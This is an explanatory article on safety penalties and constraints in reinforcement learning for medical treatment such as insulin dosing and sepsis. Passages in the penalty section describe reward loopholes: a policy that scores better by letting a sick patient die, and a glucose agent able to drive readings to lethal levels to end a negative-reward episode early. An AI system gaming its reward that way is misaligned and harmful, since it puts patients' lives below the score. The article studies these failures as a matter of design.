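# Safety penalties, constraints and long-term safety in reinforcement learning for healthcare

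## What does it mean for a program to learn treatment, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from their results. In medicine the decisions are treatments, such as how much insulin to inject now and again in an hour, or whether to give a patient with a severe infection more fluid or a drug that raises blood pressure. Researchers have applied the method to diabetes, sepsis, cancer, mechanical ventilation and schizophrenia, which all require repeated choices, each changing the patient's condition before the next. The program learns by making one number as large as possible, and if that number leaves out some danger to the patient, nothing in its training steers it away from that danger.

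### One patient on insulin

An adult with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and injects it to lower blood glucose. At six in the evening, a sensor under the patient's skin reads 210 mg/dL. The patient injected one unit of insulin an hour ago and two units three hours ago. The *state* is all the information the program has about the patient at this moment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the state of their simulated patients from sensor readings, meal history and "insulin on board", which is injected insulin that is still active. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simple rule in which an injection loses a quarter of its original amount every hour and is gone after four. By this rule, 0.75 units remain from the recent injection and 0.5 from the older one, so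 the patient has 1.25 units still active. A program given only the glucose reading would not account for the active units and could easily give too much insulin.

The program now chooses a treatment, also called an action, perhaps two more units of insulin. Ten minutes later there is a new glucose reading, the insulin on board has changed, and the patient is in the next state. Each step also produces a *reward*, a number that scores the result, such as 1 if glucose is in the healthy range and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, treatments and rewards, and the *horizon* is the period of treatment over which rewards count. A *policy* is the rule that chooses the treatment in every state, or gives a probability for each possible treatment. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

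That total usually gives less weight to what comes later. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as the *value function* of a policy. Written out step by step, it is:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\gamma^{3}r_3+\cdots\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that chooses the treatments, $s$ is the starting state, and $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the trajectories that could follow from $s$, since the same dose does not always have the same effect. For a course of fixed length, the sum stops at the horizon. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a reward 24 steps away counts for 29 per cent of an immediate one. With ten-minute steps, 24 steps take four hours, so a dangerous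 low four hours after an injection would count less than a third as much as an immediate one. With four-hour steps, they take four days.

The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets a target range for blood glucose of 70 to 180 mg/dL. A reading below 70 is hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Shaking, sweating, hunger and a racing heart may give warning, though many people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel them. Below 54, the brain begins to run short of glucose and the patient needs immediate treatment. The Association defines an episode as severe if the patient needs another person's help, whatever the reading. A severe episode can progress to seizure, coma or death. High glucose does most of its damage slowly, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The goals for most adults are therefore stricter about low glucose than high. More than 70 per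 cent of the time should be in range and up to a quarter can be above 180, but less than 4 per cent should be below 70 (about 58 minutes a day) and less than 1 per cent below 54.

### Why the learning happens away from patients

A program learns which doses work by trial and error, which takes a great many tries and includes bad doses. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* ran every learning trial for 2,000 simulated episodes. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), each virtual adult went through 30 days of warm-up with an observation every three minutes, or 14,400 decision points before the evaluation began. The study involved no real patients, because insulin dosing is too dangerous for such experiments. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for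 intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, warn that this kind of exploration may kill a patient in intensive care. Clinical trials also give people treatments of uncertain merit, but unlike trial and error over doses, they compare only regimens that doctors have some reason to think tolerable, with consent and rules for stopping.

One way around the problem is to train the program in a simulator. Most of the insulin work uses the UVA/Padova simulator or a relative of it, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as an FDA-approved simulator with 300 virtual patients who have type 1 diabetes. The study used a version with ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, each with their own insulin sensitivity, glycogen stores and speed of stomach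 emptying. In a simulator, the program can try fatal doses repeatedly without harming anyone. But real patients follow the equations only roughly, so what the program learns may not work for them.

The other way is *offline learning*, in which the program learns from stored patient records and tries no new treatment during training. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, treat it as the natural choice for medicine because they regard experimenting on patients as strictly prohibited. The records contain only what clinicians chose to do, which matters a good deal in sepsis.

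### Sepsis and the intensive-care records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall until the tissues no longer get enough oxygen. Doctors first give fluid into a vein. If the pressure stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients whose tissues get too little blood. For septic shock, the stage at which fluid alone no longer keeps the pressure up, it recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. More than 40 per cent of patients who reach this stage die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Too much fluid collects in the tissues and can injure organs days after the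 decision to give it.

Two measures recur in this work, lactate and the SOFA score. The level of lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen, although liver trouble and some drugs raise it too. Clinicians measure it repeatedly to see whether resuscitation is working. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*). The total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025 and includes newer drugs and machines, but the older sepsis studies use the original.

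Much of the sepsis research uses one database, MIMIC-III, which was drawn from routine care at a single Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adult patients admitted to intensive care between 2001 and 2012, many of them more than once. The patient died in hospital in 11.5 per cent of admissions. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, holds 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, an article on software for searching the database.

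*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how such records become a learning problem. It divides the stays of 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis into four-hour steps with 47 features. It sorts fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments at every step. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London, is built similarly. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it groups patients into 750 states and picks for each state whichever of 25 treatments most reduces mortality.

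Some of the learned policies were alarming. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, who were the sickest. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment has a poor average result in the records. Hardly any of these patients went untreated, so the records held no bad results from withholding treatment. Another program, which could decide only whether to intubate, did so far too readily because it had no other treatment available for a patient who was getting worse. The choice of patient summary also made a large difference to the policies. The researchers sorted the measurements into 100 groups and used the group as the state. When they repeated this from different random starting points, with the same data and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the original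 on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices.

### What a reward for survival leaves out

Better records would fix some of these faults, but not the problem with a reward that depends only on the outcome, because that problem comes from how success is defined.

Gottesman and colleagues use a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an average course of 13 steps. Two patients who both survive at step 13 receive the same total reward, $100 \times 0.95^{13}$, or about 51, even if one recovered steadily and the other had a night of dangerously low blood pressure and was left with damaged kidneys. That night affects the reward only so far as it changed the odds of dying, so a policy trained on survival alone does not learn to favor the smooth recovery over the hazardous one.

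This indifference holds for courses of equal length. When the lengths differ, discounting can favour the more dangerous treatment. Suppose a gentle treatment takes 13 steps and every patient survives, while a harsh one takes 6 steps and kills 15 per cent. The gentle treatment is worth $0.95^{13} \times 100$, or about 51, and the harsh one is worth $0.95^{6} \times (85 - 15)$, also about 51. A harmless-looking discount factor thus makes finishing 28 hours sooner offset a 15 per cent risk of death, a trade-off nobody would choose deliberately.

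*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a reward based only on whether the patient survived is simple and leaves less room for misspecification than one based on SOFA. However, it gives the program less information to learn from. A sepsis record may contain 20 treatment decisions but only one reward, at the end, with little to show which decision led to it. Glucose control is easier in this respect because every reading can carry a reward.

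More frequent rewards can still miss unsafe states. Several sepsis studies reward a falling SOFA score, but Yan and colleagues argue that this cannot guarantee that each state along the way is safe. SOFA is a sum of organ scores, so the total can improve while one organ gets worse. It also leaves out useful warning signs, such as lactate. The simple glucose reward has a similar problem because it gives 0 for readings of both 65 and 40, though the second may be an emergency.

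There are two remedies. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward when something dangerous happens or becomes more likely, which combines benefit and danger in one number. With a *constraint*, the program counts danger as a separate number, the *cost*, which it must keep below a stated limit while making the reward as large as it can.

### Safe at the next step, and safe throughout

Either remedy has to define safety over a specific period. A treatment is safe at the next step if it leads to an acceptable state, while a course of treatment is safe throughout if the patient stays out of danger at every step up to the horizon. Small risks add up over a course. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, the chance of harm at least once is 18 per cent.

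Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits that must hold at every step from limits on an expected total. The American Diabetes Association's ceiling of 4 per cent of time below 70 is a limit on a total, so it allows the permitted minutes to be scattered through the day or to fall all in one night. A sequence of treatments can also be hazardous even when each treatment is reasonable on its own. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, observe that learned sepsis policies recommend a vasopressor dose based only on the patient's current state. Nothing then prevents a sudden jump from one dose to the next.

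Insulin shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the patient's glucose stays high after six o'clock and the policy gives two units at six, two at seven and two at eight. Ten minutes after each injection, glucose is still far above 70, so each dose passes a check on the next step. But by the four-hour rule, the three injections leave 4.5 units active just after eight, more than twice any single dose. Kwon and colleagues design their reward and cost around predicted glucose because the current reading doesn't show this "insulin stacking". By then the insulin is already in the body, and if the policy can only choose insulin doses, even a dose of zero may not keep glucose above 70 for the rest of the night.

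## How is danger to a patient written into the reward as a penalty?

A penalty for stacked insulin, or for any other danger, changes the reward at each step to

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - w\,p_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $p_t$ measures the danger at that step and $w$ is a weight. Nothing else about the training has to change, so a penalty works with any learning method. The weight is an exchange rate between benefit and harm. If a healthy reading earns 1 point and a low one costs 10, the program gains from any change of dose that brings eleven more healthy readings and one more low. Whoever picked the 10 has accepted that trade, perhaps without noticing.

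### Crossing a threshold

Gu and Wang (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an insulin controller on one virtual adult whose glucose starts between 150 and 195 mg/dL. With $G_t$ for the current reading, the main part of their reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-100 & G_t<70 \text{ or } G_t>200 \text{ (the episode ends)}\\ -1 & G_t<100 \text{ and } G_t-G_{t-1}<0.5\\ -1 & G_t>150 \text{ and } G_t-G_{t-1}>0.5\end{cases}$$

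The 100-point penalty represents the patient's death. The 1-point penalties are warnings, given when glucose is somewhat low and not clearly rising, or somewhat high and still rising. Another term penalizes overdosing.

Fixed penalties are easy to explain to a clinician and to check, but a glucose reading of 69 incurs the same 100-point penalty as a reading of 40. Ending the episode at 70 also means that the program gets no practice during training in treating a patient at 60, and real patients with type 1 diabetes spend some time below 70 even when their treatment is going well.

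### Distance from the safe range

The obvious fix is a penalty that grows as the patient gets further from safety. For glucose, this needs some care because dangerous lows span a narrower range than highs. The *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* gives the example of a target of 100 mg/dL, where a high of 300 is four times as far from the target as a low of 50. A penalty based only on distance would therefore be much larger for the high.

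The Kovatchev blood glucose risk index corrects for this by bending the scale:

$$f(G)=1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right],\qquad \text{risk}(G)=10\,f(G)^2$$

The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end, and squaring makes deviations in both directions count as risk. For a reading of 50, $\ln G$ is 3.912, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.387. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.994, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.500. The square is 2.25, which is multiplied by 10 to give a risk of 22.5. The same steps for 250 give an $f$ of +1.498 and a risk of 22.4, so a reading 20 points below the target range has about the same risk as one 70 points above it. The risk is also nearly equal at the two ends of the range, 7.76 at 70 and 7.73 at 180. It is zero at 112.5 and reaches 100 at both 20 and 600. Readings of 65 and 40, which a simple in-range reward scores the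 same, have risks of 10.4 and 36.4.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, reports that the average of the index's low-glucose half typically accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance in significant hypoglycaemia over the following three to six months. This is good evidence that the index can forecast hypoglycaemia, but weaker evidence that a program should optimise it, because the program may lower the average in ways that did not occur among the patients studied.

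A linear penalty can produce nearly the same trade-off between low and high glucose. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that advises people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin and when to eat a snack. Its reward subtracts 7 points for every mg/dL below 70 and 2 points for every mg/dL above 180, so readings of 50 and 250 both lose 140 points. Readings inside the range earn up to 100 points, peaking at 125 mg/dL. Each hourly decision is scored on the next twelve predicted readings. In simulations fitted to 25 adults, the best version kept glucose in range 85 per cent of the time and below range 0.5 per cent, assuming that patients follow every recommendation. Random advice in the same simulations still achieved 62 per cent in range, though with 5.9 per cent below it, so glucose in these simulated patients is fairly easy to keep in range.

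In their diabetes simulator, Kwon and colleagues use a line near the range and a square further out. With glucose steady, their risk formula is

$$3\,\frac{(70-G)^+}{20}+10\left(\frac{(54-G)^+}{20}\right)^{2}+\frac{(G-180)^+}{50}+4\left(\frac{(G-250)^+}{50}\right)^{2}$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ means that a negative value counts as zero. Extra terms apply when glucose is rising from an already high level or dropping fast.

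These formulas differ in how heavily they penalise lows relative to highs. The difference is largest with the Magni risk function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used the negative of this function as its reward. The Magni function gives 70 the same score as 280, whereas the Kovatchev index gives 70 the same score as 180. Calculated with the formula in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, the Magni penalty for a reading of 70 is about seven times the penalty for 180. Fox and colleagues also tried rewards based on time in range and on distance from a target, and found that the Magni reward led to less hypoglycaemia. Both functions come from the clinical literature on glucose risk, but a program trained on one will accept trade-offs between lows and highs that the other rules out.

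### An insulin model for patients after heart surgery

Heart surgery pushes up blood glucose, even in people without diabetes, and clinicians bring it down with hourly insulin. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a program called GLUCOSE to recommend those doses for the first 24 hours. Its reward for each hour is

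$$r(G)=\begin{cases}-1 & G<70\\ 3G/175-2.2 & 70\le G<140\\ 0.2 & 140\le G<180\\ 5.6-0.03\,G & 180\le G<220\\ -1 & G\ge 220\end{cases}$$

minus a charge of 0.001 times the square of the dose in units. The table compares this with the other scores. Only the ratios within a column mean anything, because each study uses its own units.

| Steady glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev index | Khamesian and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues | Desman and colleagues |
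|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 210 | 9.4 | 1 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 140 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 | none (earns 0.2) |
| 250 | 22.4 | 140 | 1.4 | 1 |

In the last column, the reward stays constant over the range where it changes fastest in the others. If a large dose takes a patient's glucose from 250 down to 40, the reward for that hour is −1, the same as if it had stayed at 250. The reward alone gives no reason to avoid that risk. GLUCOSE learns the full distribution of possible total rewards for each dose, while most programs learn only the average. Desman and colleagues chose this design to catch rare events such as hypoglycaemia, but a reading of 40 adds the same −1 to those totals as a reading of 69.

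This design protects patients mostly through where it sets the target. Full reward starts at 140, and a reading of 100, which is normal in a healthy person, already loses about half a point. The reward therefore favors keeping blood sugar well above the danger zone. Consistent with this, GLUCOSE recommended less insulin on average than clinicians gave at every level below 180, and more above 200. The largest differences came at around 140, where clinicians in the internal test set had given 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Two other safeguards are separate from the reward: a cap of 10 units an hour and a training method (conservative Q-learning) that lowers the estimated value of doses unlike those in the records.

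Desman and colleagues use an unusually low discount factor, 0.67, because glucose changes quickly. They describe this as an effective horizon of three hours. Low glucose four hours after a dose therefore counts about a fifth as much as it would immediately after the dose.

GLUCOSE was trained on the records of 5,228 patients in the MIMIC-IV database and tested on those of another 920, plus 649 from a separate database that covers many American hospitals. Because these patients never received GLUCOSE's doses, a second learned model estimated the total reward the doses would have earned. The estimate was 0.0 in the internal test, against −1.29 for the clinicians, and −0.63 in the external test, against −1.02 for the clinicians. The internal result is biased in GLUCOSE's favor because the researchers trained 200 versions and kept the one that did best on that same test set. The external comparison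 is fairer, and its gap of 0.39 is about a third of the difference in reward between one hour on target and one hour at the worst score.

Experts also judged the doses. Two endocrinologists wrote down the insulin they would have given to ten patients from each database, knowing the patients' later glucose readings. GLUCOSE, which used only the present state, differed from their doses by an average of 0.90 units an hour in the internal group, while the doses patients actually received differed by 1.97. In the external group, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Senior intensive-care doctors with the same hindsight chose doses slightly closer to the endocrinologists' than GLUCOSE did in both groups, but not significantly so. Two more senior doctors then rated all the dosing plans without knowing whose they were, and scored GLUCOSE at least as high for safety as the clinicians.

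This is more checking than most such programs get, but it covers twenty patients, and no patient received a dose because GLUCOSE recommended it. The study also left out anyone who died in the first 24 hours, as well as 4,838 patients in the outside database with unclear drug records. Time in range was highest where clinicians gave the dose GLUCOSE would have given. That could mean the doses were right, or that when patients need little insulin, the dose is easy to agree on and their blood sugar is easy to control.

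### Charging for the dose, or for what it is likely to do

The dose penalty in GLUCOSE is small. The largest permitted dose, 10 units, subtracts 0.1 points, the same as the penalty for glucose 3.3 mg/dL above 180. Because the dose is squared, the penalty discourages one big dose but is smaller when the same insulin is split across injections. Six units in one injection subtract 0.036 points, while three injections of two units subtract 0.012 in total. This is awkward because insulin stacks up through repeated injections.

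To discourage stacking, the penalty has to depend on the insulin already active in the body. Kwon and colleagues subtract 0.03 points for every active unit above 3.5 if the program injects again. They also subtract small amounts for each unit, for each injection, and for injecting twice within half an hour. To keep the program from injecting too little, they add a penalty for doing nothing while glucose is high, which opposes the penalties for injecting. If glucose is 200 and 4.5 units are active, injecting two more units loses 0.045 points in direct penalties, while doing nothing loses 0.1. Based on these terms alone, the program should inject.

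The brake has to come from a forecast. At each five-minute step, a simple model predicts the patient's glucose for the next two hours twice, once with the proposed action and once without it. The reward is the difference in predicted risk, added up over the 24 steps:

$$R_\Delta=\sum_{k=1}^{24}\Big[C\big(G_k^{\text{no action}}\big)-C\big(G_k^{\text{action}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the risk formula given earlier. If glucose would stay at 230 for two hours without insulin and at 200 with it, the risk falls from 1.0 to 0.4 per step, and the dose gains 14.4 points. If glucose would stay at 90 without insulin, but a dose would bring it to 60 for the last eight steps, the dose loses 12 points. These amounts are much larger than the direct penalties, so the forecast determines whether a dose gains or loses points overall.

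Comparing the two forecasts also avoids penalizing the program for changes it cannot prevent. Glucose will rise after a heavy meal whatever the program does, so the rise appears in both forecasts and cancels out. This is a drawback once insulin has stacked up, because a low that is already coming also cancels out. The term can therefore penalize only the dose that caused the low, at the moment of injection, and only if the low occurs within two hours. By the four-hour rule for active insulin, half the dose is still active when the two-hour forecast ends.

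### Making death cost more than staying ill

If the penalty for death is too small relative to the other penalties, a policy can score better by letting a patient die. Suppose a policy loses 1 point for every hour the patient spends in a bad state and 50 points if the patient dies. For a very sick patient with 100 bad hours ahead, keeping the patient alive loses 100 points, while letting the patient die immediately loses only 50.

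The fault appears whenever death ends the episode and stops the running charges. If each bad step costs $c$, $n$ steps remain and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the charge for death $D$ has to satisfy

$$D \;>\; c\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1})\;=\;c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 100 with no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour it is 63, which is still more than 50. With a factor of 0.95 it is 20 and the fault disappears, but only because the program gives little weight to anything that happens after the first day or two.

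In Fox and colleagues' work on glucose control, the reward was always negative, so the agent could get a higher total by driving glucose to a lethal level and ending the episode early. They added a penalty of 100,000 for any reading below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, which is large enough to make ending the episode worse than continuing. The worst reading inside those limits carries a penalty of about 360 per step under the Magni formula, and with their discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such steps would add up to no more than 36,000.

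Later, when Fox and colleagues adapted trained programs to new virtual patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every step instead. Adding a constant doesn't change how two runs of equal length compare, but it favors runs in which the patient lives longer. Under the same formula, a step now earns a positive reward as long as glucose stays between about 33 and 623. Total rewards became steadier during training, which made learning more consistent. They did this only with programs that already controlled glucose safely.

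A fixed penalty for death must be large enough for the longest course any patient might face. The penalty can instead scale with the time left, as in the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, which subtracts 2 points for each remaining step.

A reward can penalize danger with a very large negative number, but this can make everyday dosing harder to learn. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) gives −15,000 for any step that leads to glucose at or below 39 mg/dL. Every other step receives ten times the difference between 100 and the Kovatchev index, so a perfect step receives 1,000 and a step at 70 mg/dL receives 922. For everyday dosing, the program needs to distinguish ideal glucose from the edge of hypoglycaemia, but their rewards differ by only 78 points, and the penalty is almost 200 times that difference. Many learning methods minimize the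 square of their prediction errors, so one missed catastrophe counts about 37,000 times as much as one everyday misjudgement. A few disasters early in training can then outweigh everything else. As partial remedies, Fox and colleagues replaced the squared error with one that grows more slowly for large mistakes, and Khamesian and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on their rule-based penalties.

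A penalty of −15,000 may also be too small. Suppose a dosing plan carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reading at or below 39 mg/dL at each five-minute step, of which there are 288 in a day. The expected loss is 16 points a step, the same as the loss from holding glucose at 139 instead of the ideal 112. A harmless difference of 27 mg/dL would therefore count the same as a risk that reaches 25 per cent over a day, if the steps are independent and the episode continues after such a reading. If the episode ends there, the patient's future rewards are lost as well, so the expected loss is larger. Either way, it is hard to tell from the size of a penalty how much risk a program will take without calculating the penalty's effect over the whole course.

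### Four hazards in sepsis

Sepsis has no single measurement comparable to glucose in diabetes, so there is no obvious quantity to penalize. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) penalized particular decisions instead. They looked for plainly dangerous decisions that the AI Clinician could make. It controls two drugs and can give too much or too little of either. Drawing on the literature and the views of expert clinicians, they defined four scenarios, over several rounds of revision, that could be identified in the records.

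Two of them use central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds. All pressures in the table are in mm Hg, and "blood pressure" means mean arterial pressure.

| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could arise | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
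| Highest vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose, with blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician, trained only on survival, took the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the rarest scenario, shown in the third row of the table, the difference was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every decision that fitted one of the four descriptions. They call these deductions safety constraints, but in this report's terms they are penalties, because the program can still take a hazardous decision if the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

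Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians took one of the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times, or 2.2 per cent. The original program would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, or 1.9 per cent, so retraining reduced the program's hazardous choices by about 6 per cent. The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure had gone untreated.

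One possible reason for the small effect is that the program groups patients too coarsely. If the retrained version kept the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups, with one treatment for each, a group may well contain some patients with a blood pressure of 53 and others at 60, and the program cannot treat them differently. Another possible reason is that some of the decisions were not mistakes. Clinicians who left low blood pressure untreated tended to be treating people who were less sick by other measures, with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate. Some of the patients were probably dying and receiving comfort care, despite efforts to exclude them, and a patient with bleeding around the brain may need high blood pressure. A penalty on the decision applies equally to all of these cases.

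Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. They estimate the value of the retrained policy at 90, the original at 99.5 and the clinicians' at 0. These estimates are weak evidence. The retrained policy's score includes the new penalties, so it is on a different scale from the original's. And if survival is worth 100 points, as in the similar sepsis set-up of Gottesman and colleagues, a value of 99.5 would mean that practically nobody dies, which no choice of fluids and vasopressors could achieve. The counts of hazardous decisions are more trustworthy because they depend only on what each policy recommends, not on a guess about what would have followed.

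The 30 points were set by trial and error, as an amount large enough to change the policy. Such choices can change which policies look good. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained programs to set ventilators for Covid-19 patients. The reward combined a score for oxygen and carbon dioxide levels during the stay with a score for how the stay ended, including whether the patient died. They tried six weightings of the two, from 0.25 to 8. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good by the weighting they were trained on, but 44 per cent of those did poorly when scored with the other weightings. A good score on the reward used in training is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good, and the estimated totals for GLUCOSE are evidence of this kind. Methods that set the weight automatically, described in the next section, remove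 the trial and error but still need someone to decide how much harm is acceptable.

### Penalties together with a ban

Roggeveen and colleagues did not rely on the reward to prevent abrupt changes. Their policies may move the ventilator's oxygen or pressure setting only one step up or down at a time, whatever the program expects to gain from a bigger jump. A ban of this sort, often called action masking, removes the forbidden options before the program chooses:

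$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{allowed}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the program expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. With a penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh the charge. With a ban it can't, but someone has to know in advance which actions are unacceptable in which states.

*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for use outside the hospital. Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and some of its members have care teams who help with illness, housing, food and transport. The program recommends one of nine next steps, which include help with a chronic condition, support for substance use and waiting. It loses points for every emergency visit or hospital admission and gains points in proportion to any fall in the patient's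 calculated risk score, so it can learn from improvement even when no emergency occurs. It also earns bonuses for avoiding an emergency and for choosing a step that matches the patient's main problem. It loses points for unsuitable steps, and a mask rules out steps that break clinical rules or are inappropriate for the patient's current state.

The data covered 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. Basu and colleagues trained a second model to predict how patients would respond, and used it to compare the program with usual care in a test group of 318. The model predicted emergencies for 46 per cent of patients under the program and 58 per cent under usual care, a difference of 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). An alternative calculation put the difference at 11.2 points. Nobody has tested this in a trial, and the published results do not separate the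 effect of the penalties from that of the ban.

There is a more serious doubt about where the predicted benefit comes from. The program recommended substance-use support 26 per cent of the time, while care teams had chosen it in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. It recommended mental health support 4 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in practice. Basu and colleagues read patient charts and concluded that the program often picked up substance use that the teams had missed behind anxiety or depression. They may be right, but the records contain almost no examples of what happens after substance-use support, so the predicted benefit is an extrapolation for a quarter of the program's recommendations. Neither the penalties nor the mask guards against this, because a step can be appropriate on paper and still have effects that the data cannot reveal.

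## When is a penalty not enough, and how does an explicit constraint work?

A penalty trades risk against benefit at a fixed rate, so it suits a patient who can say how much extra risk they would accept for a better chance of recovery. Most clinical safety standards set limits instead. The American Diabetes Association's goal, for example, is less than 4 per cent of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, and no number of healthy readings makes up for exceeding that limit. To train a program to meet this goal with a penalty, someone has to guess the penalty's weight, train the program, count the low readings and repeat the process with a new weight if there are too many.

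### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) makes the ceiling part of the problem. At each step the program receives the usual reward $r_t$ and, separately, a cost $c_t$ for danger. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the task as

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

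Here $J$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. For the 4 per cent goal, the cost could be 1 for each five-minute reading below 70 and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the limit for one day's 288 readings is 11.5.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. The Association's ceilings for time below 70, below 54 and above 180 can therefore stay separate, whereas a penalty would need three weights and would let an improvement on one offset a breach of another. If no policy meets every limit, training with penalties still returns a policy, but the CMDP has no solution, so clinicians know they must relax a limit or find another treatment.

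Because $J_C$ is an average over trajectories, a policy can meet the limit while some patients come to harm far more often than others.

### Two treatments and a limit of 5 per cent

A single decision is enough to show the difference between a penalty and a constraint. Suppose a hospital can treat an illness in two ways and will accept severe adverse events in at most 5 per cent of patients.

| | Recovery | Severe adverse event |
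|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80% | 10% |
| Treatment B | 74% | 2% |

With a reward of 1 for each recovery and a penalty of $w$ for each adverse event, A is worth $0.80-0.10w$ and B is worth $0.74-0.02w$. The two are equal when $0.06=0.08w$, which gives $w=0.75$. Below that weight, the program gives everyone A, and 10 per cent of patients have an adverse event, twice the limit. Above it, the program gives everyone B, and only 2 per cent have an adverse event, but the hospital gives up recoveries that its limit would have allowed.

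The constrained optimum lies in between. If a share $p$ of patients receives A, the rate of adverse events is $0.02+0.08p$, which reaches 5 per cent at $p=0.375$. Giving A to 37.5 per cent of patients and B to the rest produces a recovery rate of

$$0.375\times 0.80+0.625\times 0.74=0.7625$$

or 76.25 per cent. No penalty weight leads the program to this mixture. At exactly 0.75, A and B are both worth 0.725, and so is every mixture of them, including A for everyone. The program has no reason to stop at 37.5 per cent.

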